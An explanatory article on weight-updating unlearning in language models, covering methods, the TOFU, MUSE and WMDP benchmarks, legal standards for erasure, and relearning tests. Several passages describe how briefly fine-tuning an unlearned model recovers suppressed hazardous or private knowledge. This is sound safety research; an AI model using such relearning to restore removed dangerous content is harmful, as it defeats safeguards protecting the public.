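# Unlearning by weight updates in large language models: cost, damage, data needs, doubtful removal, and the alternatives these motivate

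## What it means to update a language model so that it forgets

Machine unlearning means modifying a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if it had never encountered some part of its training data. Researchers first studied it for classifiers, largely because European data-protection law gives people a right to have personal data erased. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, added further reasons to study it because they can reproduce copyrighted books, recite private details about people and answer questions that would help someone build a weapon. The usual method is to train the finished model a little more, with an objective meant to remove the unwanted content. This is called weight-updating unlearning, and critics object to it on several grounds.

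### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To write, it picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on numbers called weights, or parameters. Llama-2-7B, a model that many unlearning experiments use, has about seven billion of them.

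The weights start out random. In pretraining, a developer runs the model over a large body of text, often trillions of tokens from the web, and after each batch adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that came next more probable. The error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The gradient is the rate at which the loss would change with each weight, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure from the pretrained weights on a much smaller, more specific dataset.

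Each training example slightly adjusts nearly all the weights, and later examples adjust the same weights again. Whatever the model retains from a sentence about someone's birthplace is therefore a small contribution to weights that also serve grammar, geography and other people's biographies, so there is no separate record to delete, as there would be in a database. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) taught a model facts about invented authors and then made it unlearn 5% of them. Its answers about the other invented authors deteriorated sharply, its answers about real authors deteriorated less, and its general knowledge of the world hardly changed. They call this knowledge entanglement. The evidence is indirect, because it shows that an imprecise update also affects related facts, but a more precise method might still find a more local trace. Some of the methods surveyed in *SoK*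 (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) try to locate the parameters most involved in the unwanted content and prune them.

### The forget set, the retain set and the retrained reference

The forget set $D_f$ holds the examples whose influence or content is to be removed. The retain set $D_r$ is, in theory, the rest of the training data $D$, but in practice it is often a sample of that data or a substitute such as encyclopedia text. Some requests don't list documents but ask a developer to remove all knowledge of a person or a book. According to Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, developers of unlearning methods usually handle such requests by writing a set of examples about that entity and using it as the forget set.

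The retrained reference is the model that training from scratch on only the retained data $D_r$ would produce. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, define the task as fine-tuning the existing model until it behaves like this reference. How close the match must be, and how to measure it, are separate questions. Retraining would meet the goal directly, but it is too expensive to repeat for every request. The reference therefore serves only for evaluation, as Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) point out in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*.

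Researchers can build a reference model with less compute by starting from a pretrained model that has never seen the material. They fine-tune one copy on the forget and retain sets together, and another on the retain set only. They then apply unlearning to the first copy and use the second as the reference. However, such experiments test the forgetting of content learned during a short fine-tuning, while most real complaints concern content from pretraining.

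### Four ways to update the weights

In the formulas below, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a dataset. Fine-tuning lowers each loss $\mathcal{L}$ step by step.

**Gradient ascent** turns ordinary training around. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right],$$

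which amounts to climbing the usual loss on the forget set. The hope is that climbing roughly undoes the earlier descent. But a logarithm can fall for ever, so the updates have no natural stopping point and can wreck the model.

**Gradient difference** adds ordinary descent on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

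The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of retention relative to forgetting; Maini and colleagues weight the two terms equally. A common variant replaces the second term with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on the retain set.

**Negative preference optimization** (NPO) adapts a technique for training models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Zhang and colleagues treat every forget-set answer as rejected and drop the preferred one:

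$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning (the "reference" in the sense of a starting point, and so a different thing from the retrained reference). The gradient is that of gradient ascent, with each example multiplied by a weight

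$$W=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}.$$

At the start, the two models are identical and $W=1$. As an answer becomes less probable, $W$ shrinks and training pushes the answer's probability down less strongly. With $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, $W$ falls to about 0.18 when the answer's probability has fallen by a factor of ten billion. A twenty-token answer reaches that point when each token is about a third as likely as before, because the answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

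**Representation misdirection for unlearning** (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced, ignores output probabilities and works inside the network. A language model processes text in successive layers, and each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, its activation. Let $h_\theta(t)$ be the activation of token $t$ at a chosen layer $\ell$, and $h_0(t)$ the same activation in a frozen copy of the original model. RMU minimises

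$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\theta(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2\right]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\theta(t)-h_0(t)\rVert^2\right],$$

where $L_f$ and $L_r$ are the lengths of the texts in tokens, $\mathbf{u}$ is a random direction fixed at the outset, $c$ sets how large the target vector is, and $\alpha$ weights the retain term. On hazardous text the activations drift towards a large, meaningless vector that the later layers cannot process well, while on harmless text they stay where they were. Only layers $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$ change, which saves memory.

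### One question through a gradient-difference step

Carmen Montenegro is one of the invented authors in *TOFU*. The dataset pairs a question about the author's main genre with the answer "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." After fine-tuning on such pairs, the model answers most of the questions correctly. Suppose a developer now wants it to forget this author.

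The training program feeds in the question with its correct answer and reads off the probability of each answer token, given everything before it. Say the model assigns 0.95 to "Historical" after "in the genre of". That token contributes $-\ln 0.95\approx 0.05$ to the loss. The average over all the answer's tokens is the forget loss $\ell_f$. The program then draws at random one question about an author whom the model should keep, and computes the retain loss $\ell_r$ in the same way. Leaving aside the rescaling that the optimiser applies, each weight then moves according to

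$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla \ell_f - \eta\,\nabla \ell_r ,$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ is $10^{-5}$ and the gradients pool 32 examples. When the forget set covers 20 authors, and so 400 questions, a pass through it takes about a dozen such updates, and Maini and colleagues run five passes. After some of them the probability of "Historical" might stand at 0.3, for a loss of about 1.2. The objective does not specify where the lost probability should go. It may go to "Romance", or to nonsense.

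The step changes the weights without first locating those that store facts about Carmen Montenegro. It also penalises every token of the answer equally, although only "Historical Fiction" carries the fact and the rest is a name and ordinary English. Training on the retain example, whose answer probably has a similar structure, raises the probability of the ordinary English again. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is why the retain term can improve the forgetting itself. When they used NPO with a retain term to forget 10% of the authors, the model matched the retrained reference more closely as they raised the retain weight from 0 to 2, but less closely when they raised it further to 5. Where both examples depend on the same weights, the update can only compromise between forgetting one and retaining the other.

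### The benchmarks TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, consists of 200 invented authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each, all written by GPT-4. The model must forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and keep the rest, along with what it knew about real authors and the world. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine measurements on the material to keep, so one very low measurement makes the whole score low. Forget quality is based on a ratio for each forget-set question, the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased right answer. A statistical test compares the distribution of these ratios with that of the retrained reference model. A p-value above 0.05 means that the test detects no significant difference between the two. None of the four baseline methods in the original paper reached that level, even when forgetting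 only two authors. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the field's de facto testbed.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on real text. One forget set comes from BBC news articles (0.8 million tokens, with 1.6 million tokens of other BBC articles to retain) and another from the Harry Potter novels (1.1 million tokens, with half a million tokens of fan-wiki articles to retain). The benchmark measures verbatim recall, the ability to answer questions about the text, traces showing that the text was once in the training data, performance on the retain set, and how that performance holds up as forget sets grow and as requests arrive one after another. On questions about the news articles to be forgotten, the original model scores 63.9 and the reference model, retrained without those articles, still scores 33.1, so the target for unlearning should not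 be zero. Gradient difference lowers the score to 31.0, close to the reference, but it scores only 27.3 on the articles to retain, compared with the reference's 55.0.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests dangerous knowledge with 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions stand in for more sensitive information that its makers did not want to publish. The forget sets are biology papers and passages from the code-hosting site GitHub, and the retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues leave chemistry out of the unlearning because they doubt that the benefit outweighs the harm to general ability. Unlearning succeeds if accuracy on WMDP falls close to the 25% expected from random guessing, with little loss on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation. On the model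 Zephyr-7B, RMU cut biosecurity accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2% and cybersecurity accuracy from 44.0% to 28.2%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 58.1% to 57.1%. The scoring does not include a comparison with a retrained model, so WMDP measures lost accuracy but not whether the model resembles one that was never trained on the material. Researchers still use the benchmark in much this form, for example in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026).

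### The argument against updating the weights

The objections to weight-updating unlearning combine into an argument:

1. Weight updates are costly.
2. They can do lasting collateral damage, that is, destroy knowledge or ability that the operator meant to keep.
3. They need forget and retain data that are hard to get.
4. They may leave the information in the weights.
5. An outsider cannot check whether they worked.
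6. So other approaches deserve preference.

Each of these premises has some basis, but they are not equally well supported. Any claim that unlearning is costly should say what it is being compared with, since Lee and colleagues call the cost of the methods they tested negligible beside that of retraining. On data, Maini and colleagues concede that their benchmark supplies datasets that a developer would struggle to find in practice. The worry about leftover information depends on the difference between removal and suppression. Content is removed if nobody can recover it from the weights with a stated amount of effort, and suppressed if the model merely stops producing it. Ren and colleagues collect findings that methods meant to remove content may only suppress it. Tiwary and colleagues observe that the usual evaluations give the person who asked for deletion no evidence that it happened.

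Critics also say that unlearning is hard to reverse, which can be true of the damage it does even when the forgotten content is easy to recover. Lee and colleagues warn that unlearning can degrade a model's abilities in ways that are difficult to recover. An operator who saved a copy of the old weights can repair the damage by going back to them, but this also restores everything the update was supposed to delete. Someone else who gets hold of the unlearned model may be able to recover the deleted content easily. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes "easily reversible changes" to standard RMU, meaning that a little further training can bring the forgotten material back. Both problems can arise from a single update because the abilities it damages are different from the content it hides. For example, an update could permanently worsen a model's performance on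 virology coursework while suppressing the hazardous material only temporarily.

The conclusion also depends on an unlisted premise, that the alternatives do better on the same counts. A filter on a model's outputs leaves the information in the weights by design, so doubts about whether weight updates remove information are no reason to prefer a filter. A developer can guarantee removal by arranging the training in advance so that only part of it has to be redone, but Qiu and colleagues note that this cannot help with a model that has already been trained. The purpose also matters, since Ren and colleagues suggest that compliance with data-protection law may demand removal, while suppression may be enough for a company that only wants its chatbot to stop giving harmful answers.

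## What standard of forgetting is being promised

Whether an unlearning update has worked depends on what the developer promised. Researchers usually compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the data to be forgotten. Regulators, courts and safety teams often want a different assurance, such as that nobody can get a person's home address out of the model. An update can meet one of these standards and fail another.

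### Retrain equivalence and (ε, δ)-unlearning

An unlearned model satisfies retrain equivalence if its predictions match those of the retrained reference to within some tolerance. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, measure the mismatch on $m$ test inputs as

$$d(\theta_u,\theta_r)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert \text{Pred}(\theta_u,x_i)-\text{Pred}(\theta_r,x_i)\rVert^2,$$

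where $\theta_u$ stands for the weights of the unlearned model, $\theta_r$ for those of the reference, and $\text{Pred}(\theta,x_i)$ for a model's predictions on the input $x_i$. The unlearned model passes if $d$ is no larger than a tolerance $\tau$ chosen beforehand. A great deal depends on the test inputs. If none of them touches the forgotten material, the original model may pass without any unlearning at all.

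This definition compares one model with one other. Training is partly random, however, because the weights start at random values and the program shuffles the data, so retraining twice gives two slightly different models. The definition called $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning therefore compares the probabilities with which two procedures produce each possible model. It is modelled on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that no single record has much effect on the result of a computation. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give it in the following form. Let $\mathcal{A}(D_r)$ be the random outcome of training on the retain set alone, and $\mathcal{U}$ the outcome of training on everything and then unlearning the forget set. For every set $R$ of possible weights,

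$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D_r)\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\mathcal{U}\in R]+\delta,\qquad \Pr[\mathcal{U}\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D_r)\in R]+\delta .$$

In words, retraining and unlearning must have nearly the same probability of producing any given kind of model. The two probabilities may differ by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small allowance $\delta$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, the factor is about 1.105. If retraining has a 20% chance of producing a model that recites a certain poem, unlearning must have a chance between about 18.1% and 22.1%. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the unlearning is exact.

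The $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ standard is hard to meet because it covers the weights as well as the answers, and two models can give the same answers from different weights. It is also hard to check, because estimating the probabilities would take many retraining runs and no one can tell from a finished model's weights which data produced them.

Neither definition requires the model to fail on the forget set. As the MUSE scores showed, a retrained model can still answer some questions about articles it was never trained on, so a model that refuses all of them does not meet the standard, even though it appears to have forgotten more.

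### Removing examples or removing a concept

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers use the word "unlearning" for two different tasks. They call the first "untraining", which means removing the influence of the particular examples in the forget set $D_f$. They would reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour those examples represent. If $D_{\text{full}}$ is the set of all training examples of the concept, untraining aims at the model $\mathcal{A}(D\setminus D_f)$ and unlearning at $\mathcal{A}(D\setminus D_{\text{full}})$.

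They illustrate this with a dataset of shapes, all of which the original model predicts correctly. The forget set contains two circles and one star. Many other circles remain in the data, but few other stars. After perfect untraining, the model still gets the two circles right, because it can learn about circles from the rest, and it gets the star wrong. After perfect unlearning it gets all circles and stars wrong, including those that nobody put in the forget set. (The illustration assumes that a model which has never seen a circle or a star cannot predict one.)

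The effect of untraining depends on how much the model relied on each example. If a photograph of a cat is mislabelled "chair", a classifier trained on it learns to call that cat a chair. No other picture would teach it that answer, so untraining the photograph will change the answer back. Untraining an ordinary, correctly labelled photograph of a cat may require no update. A model trained with differential privacy is an extreme case, because no single example influenced it much and untraining one requires almost no change. Removing the concept "cat" from the same model would still require a large change.

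In *TOFU*, the forget set holds all 20 questions about each author to be forgotten, so removing the examples and removing the subject are the same task. The two tasks differ in safety work, where a developer has some examples of hazardous text and wants to remove the rest of the subject from the model too. Algorithms designed for untraining, which removes only the examples, tend to fail when the forget set covers only part of the unwanted material. The usual privacy test, which measures how well an attacker can guess whether a given text was in the training data, can also mislead here. A model may pass it for every text in the forget set while retaining knowledge of the subject from other texts.

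Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, also want to split the term, but the other way round. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, the deletion of a precisely specified set of data, judged against the retrained model. They would use other names, such as suppression, editing or alignment, for making a model refuse harmful requests or stop talking about a person. So a paper that claims "unlearning" in one proposal's sense is not claiming it in the other's.

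The dispute about the word reflects a disagreement about whether a concept has a retrained reference. Triantafillou and colleagues define one, but they admit that a few examples do not determine which concept they represent, and they exclude general abilities that have no natural set of training examples. Yoon and colleagues think somebody has to decide what counts as part of the concept. Forgetting how to make a bomb might mean losing the step-by-step instructions or losing a good deal of chemistry, and forgetting Stephen King might or might not include the film adaptations. They consider these policy choices that no training set can settle. This seems right for broad subjects like chemistry, but it is less convincing for an invented author in *TOFU*, where anyone can list every relevant example.

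Their other argument concerns evaluation. Suppose a company trains a model on mathematical solutions taken without permission from a competitor's model, and the model becomes better at mathematics in general. If the company then fine-tuned the model to refuse the original problems, it would score very well on any test that counts refusals as forgetting, but it would keep the general improvement. Retrain equivalence requires the model to lose whatever ability the retrained model lacks, so whichever wording is chosen, the test has to include new mathematical problems.

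Some researchers prefer to keep "unlearning" as an umbrella term and distinguish "data unlearning" from "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues accept this if each label comes with a stated guarantee. Triantafillou and colleagues object to the similar pair "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning" because it is unclear whether the words describe the algorithm's input or its output. Either vocabulary is adequate as long as a paper names the model that the unlearned model is meant to match.

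### When the kept data give the answer away

If a newspaper asks a developer to delete an article that mentions that Paris is the capital of France, a model retrained without the article would still learn the fact from thousands of other documents. Under retrain equivalence, the unlearned model should therefore still give the right answer, and an update that made it less likely to do so would be a mistake. The same reasoning applies to somebody's home address that has been copied across hundreds of websites when the forget set contains only one of the copies. The unlearned model may recite the address and still satisfy the definition. Yoon and colleagues accept this consequence. They argue that a model may answer from the remaining data if those data are authorised, and that a developer who wants it to withhold the answer anyway is asking for a policy on outputs.

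Removing the concept would help with the copies, provided that the developer can find them all. It is harder to decide what to remove when no remaining document states the fact but several imply it. A model trained without any sentence naming the French capital could still infer it from documents about the government buildings and embassies in Paris. If $D_{\text{full}}$ excludes those documents, the reference model can still produce the answer, but if it includes them, the developer has to delete much of the model's knowledge about Paris.

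*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), an analysis by computer scientists and lawyers, collects harder examples. A model retrained without a given phone number may still produce it, since it has learned what phone numbers look like. If a user enters a person's address and age, the model may infer that person's health from what it learned about similar people, even though its training data contained nothing about that person. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures, will draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, probably because people had uploaded their own holiday photographs from Disney World. It was in effect already trained without the copyright owner's images, so retraining without them would not remove the mouse.

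Retrain equivalence is still a reasonable definition, but these examples show that it concerns the model's history, while people who complain about a model are often worried about what others can learn from it.

### Why the order of training matters

Retrain equivalence assumes that the retained data determine how the model should behave. But developers train language models in stages, for example on web text, then on instructions, then on refusals of dangerous requests, and changing the order of the stages changes the final weights. Yu and colleagues call an unlearning method local if it trains only on the forget set, as plain gradient ascent and NPO without a retain term do. They ask whether a local method can reach the retrained reference regardless of the order of the stages.

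They prove that the answer is no for gradient ascent on a simple kind of model, linear regression with more weights than the data can pin down. One copy of the model trains on dataset A and then on dataset B, the other on B and then on A. In each stage the model fits the new data while paying a penalty for moving away from its previous weights, so some trace of the earlier stage remains. Both copies then perform gradient ascent on the same $k$ forget examples, with step size $\eta$. Write $X_U$ for the matrix of those examples' inputs and $\Delta_t$ for the difference between the two sets of weights after $t$ steps. Then

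$$\Delta_t=\left(I+\frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^{\top}X_U\right)^{t}\Delta_0 .$$

The formula holds because the gradient of a squared error is linear in the weights. When one update is subtracted from the other, the correct answers cancel and only the difference between the models remains. At each step, the part of that difference that affects predictions on the forget examples grows by at least a constant factor, and the rest does not change. The theorem shows that, for large enough $t$, the distance $d$ between the two models' predictions on a sufficiently large test set after $t$ steps is at least $C(1+\rho)^{2t}$, where the positive constants $C$ and $\rho$ depend on the data and the initial difference. This distance grows at least exponentially, so the two models cannot both stay close to a single reference.

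A model with a single weight $\theta$ shows the arithmetic. Let the only forget example have input 1 and correct answer $y$, so that the model predicts $\theta$ and its error is $(\theta-y)^2$. With $\eta=0.05$, each step of gradient ascent is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+0.1\,(\theta-y).$$

Suppose the two training orders have left the weights 0.01 apart. Subtracting one update from the other cancels $y$, and the gap grows by 10% per step, reaching $0.01\times1.1^{50}\approx1.17$ after 50 steps. At the start, a reference halfway between the models is within 0.005 of each. After 50 steps, at least one model is more than 0.58 away from any reference.

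Giving each training order its own reference, the model retrained in that same order, does not save gradient ascent in the long run. The two references stay a fixed distance apart while the gap between the unlearned models keeps growing, so at least one model must eventually move away from its own reference. A more serious objection is that the update pushes each model away from $y$ by 10% a step, so it carries almost any model away from any fixed target if it runs for long enough, and researchers already knew that gradient ascent eventually wrecks a model. After five steps, the gap in the example is still only 0.016. The practical question is whether real language models diverge before anyone would stop the update.

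### Four orderings of the same training

Yu and colleagues tested this on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model in four stages, on general instructions, the fictitious authors in *TOFU*, school mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. They made four versions of each model by placing the refusal stage first, second, third or last and keeping the other three in the same order. They then unlearned the refusals. Refusals are an odd target for unlearning, but the design is clean because, without the refusal stage, all four versions of a model have the same training history. Apart from chance, they therefore share one retrained reference.

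The versions did not converge on it. The table gives the forget score after one pass of NPO. The score is the fall in the average log-probability of the refusals, so a higher score means more forgetting.

| Model | Refusals first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.93 | 0.66 | 1.22 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.18 | 2.21 | 3.45 | 0.68 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
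| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.76 | 4.00 | 3.07 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.12 | 1.02 | 2.31 | −0.86 |

Forgetting was slowest when the model had just learned the refusals, which Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. In the largest Qwen model, the refusals even became more probable. The researchers also tried gradient ascent and SimNPO, a version of NPO whose loss does not compare the model with its state before unlearning. They report one exception to the recency effect among the 15 combinations of model and method, but their scores show two, both for Qwen models under SimNPO. The order also affected the damage to other abilities. For Llama-2-13B and Qwen2.5-14B, the change in accuracy on school mathematics differed by more than 20 percentage points between the best and worst orderings.

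Different starting points do not fully explain this. In two of the Llama models, versions that began with nearly identical predictions on both the refusals and the material to keep still diverged within a few updates. In a smaller experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, the order of training also affected how far forgetting spread. The researchers trained the model on two differently worded harmful answers and a refusal for each of 40 unsafe questions, in one of six orders, and then unlearned one of the harmful answers. The other harmful answer also became improbable in two of the orders but survived in the other four.

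The experiments show that the local methods cannot be right for every training history, but not how wrong they are for a particular one, because they did not measure how far any version was from the retrained reference. Yu and colleagues also limit their conclusion to methods that use only gradients on the forget set. It does not cover gradient difference or RMU, which use retain data. Nor does it cover methods that prepare for deletion during the original training, or certified methods that assume more access to the data or the model. The result therefore counts against the least demanding weight updates and leaves open whether the others can reach retrain equivalence.

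### Personal data

The complaint behind a privacy request determines which standard fits. A person who never consented to the use of their data may want its influence gone, whatever the model says afterwards. Bogen and colleagues point out that suppressing outputs may not remedy that complaint, while inferences from other people's properly collected data may be no problem. Retrain equivalence is the natural standard for this kind of complaint. Papers on unlearning commonly assume that the European right to erasure, in Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), extends to trained models, but lawyers still debate this.

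The closest thing to an official standard is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities. The opinion, which guides how those authorities judge AI models, states that personal data from the training set may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even if nobody designed the model to reveal them. Authorities should treat a model as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining the personal data of people in the training set is insignificant, both by direct extraction and through queries. They have to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. A model that anyone can download may need to withstand tougher attacks than one that only a company's employees can reach. The GDPR does not apply to the operation of an anonymous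 model.

Retrain equivalence and the EDPB's test are different standards, and meeting one does not imply meeting the other. A model may match its retrained reference exactly and still fail the EDPB's test because a person's deleted address also appeared on another website that stayed in the training data. A model may also pass that test even though someone's records influenced its weights, as long as nobody can recover anything about that person.

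The opinion lists post-training techniques "that attempt to remove or suppress personal data", alongside output filters, among the voluntary measures that can help a company justify its use of data, but it does not prescribe unlearning. If a company processed data unlawfully, authorities may order it to erase part of the dataset or, where that is impossible, the whole dataset or the model itself. They should weigh technical and financial feasibility, and whether the company could correct the problem by retraining. Suppression has some precedent in European law, however. Bogen and colleagues recount that in 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that Google could honour erasure requests by removing links from its search results in the relevant countries, without deleting the underlying data.

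### Copyright

For copyright, the most direct judicial statement so far comes from Munich's regional court, the Landgericht (LG) München I. GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. With web search turned off, its lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a given song's lyrics were, and received much of the text. LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) held that a model which has memorised lyrics contains a copy of them in the legal sense. According to the judgment's headnotes, nobody has to identify a separate record inside the model, because a text can be fixed in the parameters even when it is broken up among them. The legal website datenrecht.ch summarises the ruling as saying it is enough that the texts are reproducibly present.

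The court's order treats the copy in the model and the copy in the chatbot's answers as separate infringements and prohibits both, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. An output filter would block the copy in the answers but leave the one in the model. The case has gone to appeal. In July 2026 the same court ruled against the music generator Suno over six songs and expressly prohibited storing them in Germany as model parameters (LG München I, 2026). GEMA had argued in that case that Suno's newer safeguards only kept the songs out of the outputs and did not address memorisation.

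If higher courts uphold this reasoning, the standard in Germany will be removal of the protected text, and suppressing it will not be enough. Retrain equivalence would meet that standard only if the forget set included every copy of the lyrics from which the model could have memorised them.

American courts instead ask whether an output is "substantially similar" to a protected work, and Bogen and colleagues stress that there is no formula for deciding this. They also warn that a company might retrain without an artist's work, get a similar picture from the new model, and claim that it would have come up with the picture independently. That result would prove little if other copies or imitations of the work remained in the training data. A different picture from the retrained model would also be weak evidence that the original model copied the work, since two models trained on exactly the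 same data can answer the same prompt quite differently.

### Dangerous knowledge

A developer who wants a model to be useless for making weapons has little reason to care about retrain equivalence, because deleting a set of documents doesn't determine what a user can do with the model. Bogen and colleagues give the example of school chemistry, from which a capable model can derive the formulas of toxic molecules. Deleting the papers on such molecules would not prevent this, and deleting school chemistry would ruin the model for harmless purposes. A user who already has a recipe can also paste it into the prompt and ask about the difficult steps, and a model that has unlearned the recipe may still be able to explain them.

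WMDP's multiple-choice questions do not test for this, so Yoon and colleagues describe the benchmark as a measure of suppressed capability. Suppression can be a good goal, but a promise of it needs to state whom it is meant to stop, because a chatbot user has fewer means than someone who has downloaded the weights and can train them further. Bogen and colleagues note that a company's filters cannot accompany a model released for download. For such models, a useful promise would specify removal and how much effort an attacker would need to restore the knowledge.

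## Whether the information has left the weights

If a model that used to give Carmen Montenegro's genre as historical fiction answers "Romance" after unlearning, the update may have removed the fact or only suppressed it. A low score on forget-set questions doesn't distinguish the two, because it measures only how the model answers one wording of each question in ordinary use. Gradient ascent can lower the probability of "Historical" after a particular phrase without changing whatever connects the author to the genre. To tell removal from suppression, researchers have to try to recover the information.

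### What removal would mean

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by means of a thought experiment. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine a second world in which it dates from 1949 and all the training data agree. Training in the two worlds produces different weights. If unlearning has removed the date, nobody who inspects the final weights can tell which world they came from. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Removal then requires

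$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The weights may still differ by chance from run to run, as long as the difference gives no hint of the answer. The definition only makes sense for answers that general knowledge doesn't supply. Anyone could guess that the organisation is less than a million years old.

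This standard is stricter than requiring that the information withstand a stated amount of effort to recover it. Experiments can show that a model fails the standard but not that it meets it, since a cleverer recovery attempt might still succeed. Deeb and Roger concede that safety may require less, such as only making the information hard enough to reach.

### The logic of a relearning test

In a relearning test, researchers briefly fine-tune the unlearned model and check whether the forgotten content returns. If they fine-tune on the forgotten content itself, the result is hard to interpret. Accuracy may return after fifty updates because the model still held the facts or because fifty updates are enough to teach them, and there is no obvious baseline for telling which.

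Deeb and Roger test whether facts remain in the weights by splitting the facts to be unlearned at random into two sets, T and V. They unlearn both, fine-tune on T and measure accuracy on V. The facts are independent, so learning that one event happened in 1948 shouldn't help with the date of another. If accuracy on V rises anyway, the answers must still have been in the weights. This can happen when unlearning has taught the model a general tendency to avoid such questions, because fine-tuning on T reverses that tendency for V as well.

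They tried this on Llama 3 8B with three kinds of fact from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, WMDP questions with overlapping ones removed, and MMLU questions arranged so that T and V covered different subjects. T held 628 questions and V held 157. They unlearned the facts with gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, and considered only updates that lowered accuracy on material the model was meant to keep by no more than 5%. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after training on T, divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same training. It was at least 88% for every method and dataset.

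The ratio slightly overstates how much knowledge is recovered, because guessing among four options already gives 25%. If the original model scores 65%, a recovery rate of 88% means an accuracy of about 57%, which is four fifths of the way from guessing to the original score. The need to preserve other abilities doesn't explain why the knowledge survived, because fine-tuning on T still brought back the years of events when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retained material dropped to 25%.

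Two checks support the design. In the first, the researchers built a model whose weights certainly held the information. They taught it random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by updating only the second half. Accuracy on these birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and the relearning test raised it to 83%. In the second, they fine-tuned a model on T that had never seen any of the birthdays. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, so the procedure itself raised accuracy only about six points above guessing.

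Failure to recover V would be weaker evidence, because an update might hide each fact in a different part of the network. Training on some facts would then leave the others hidden.

*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, an essay by Roger about the same experiments, drew the objection that the test could wrongly indicate that removed information was still there. A reader suggested that even if everything about Harry Potter were removed from a model, the remaining knowledge might let the model reconstruct it after a little fine-tuning on related text. The reply was that an attacker could exploit this too. The objection has some force for a connected story, where the remaining parts constrain the missing ones, but not for a random birthday, which can't be inferred from other facts.

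### Facts added by fine-tuning

On the birthdays, which also served as a fourth dataset, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 35%. Because a model fine-tuned on the birthdays answers nearly all of them correctly, rates this low are close to what a model that had never seen them would reach. These two methods may really have removed the facts.

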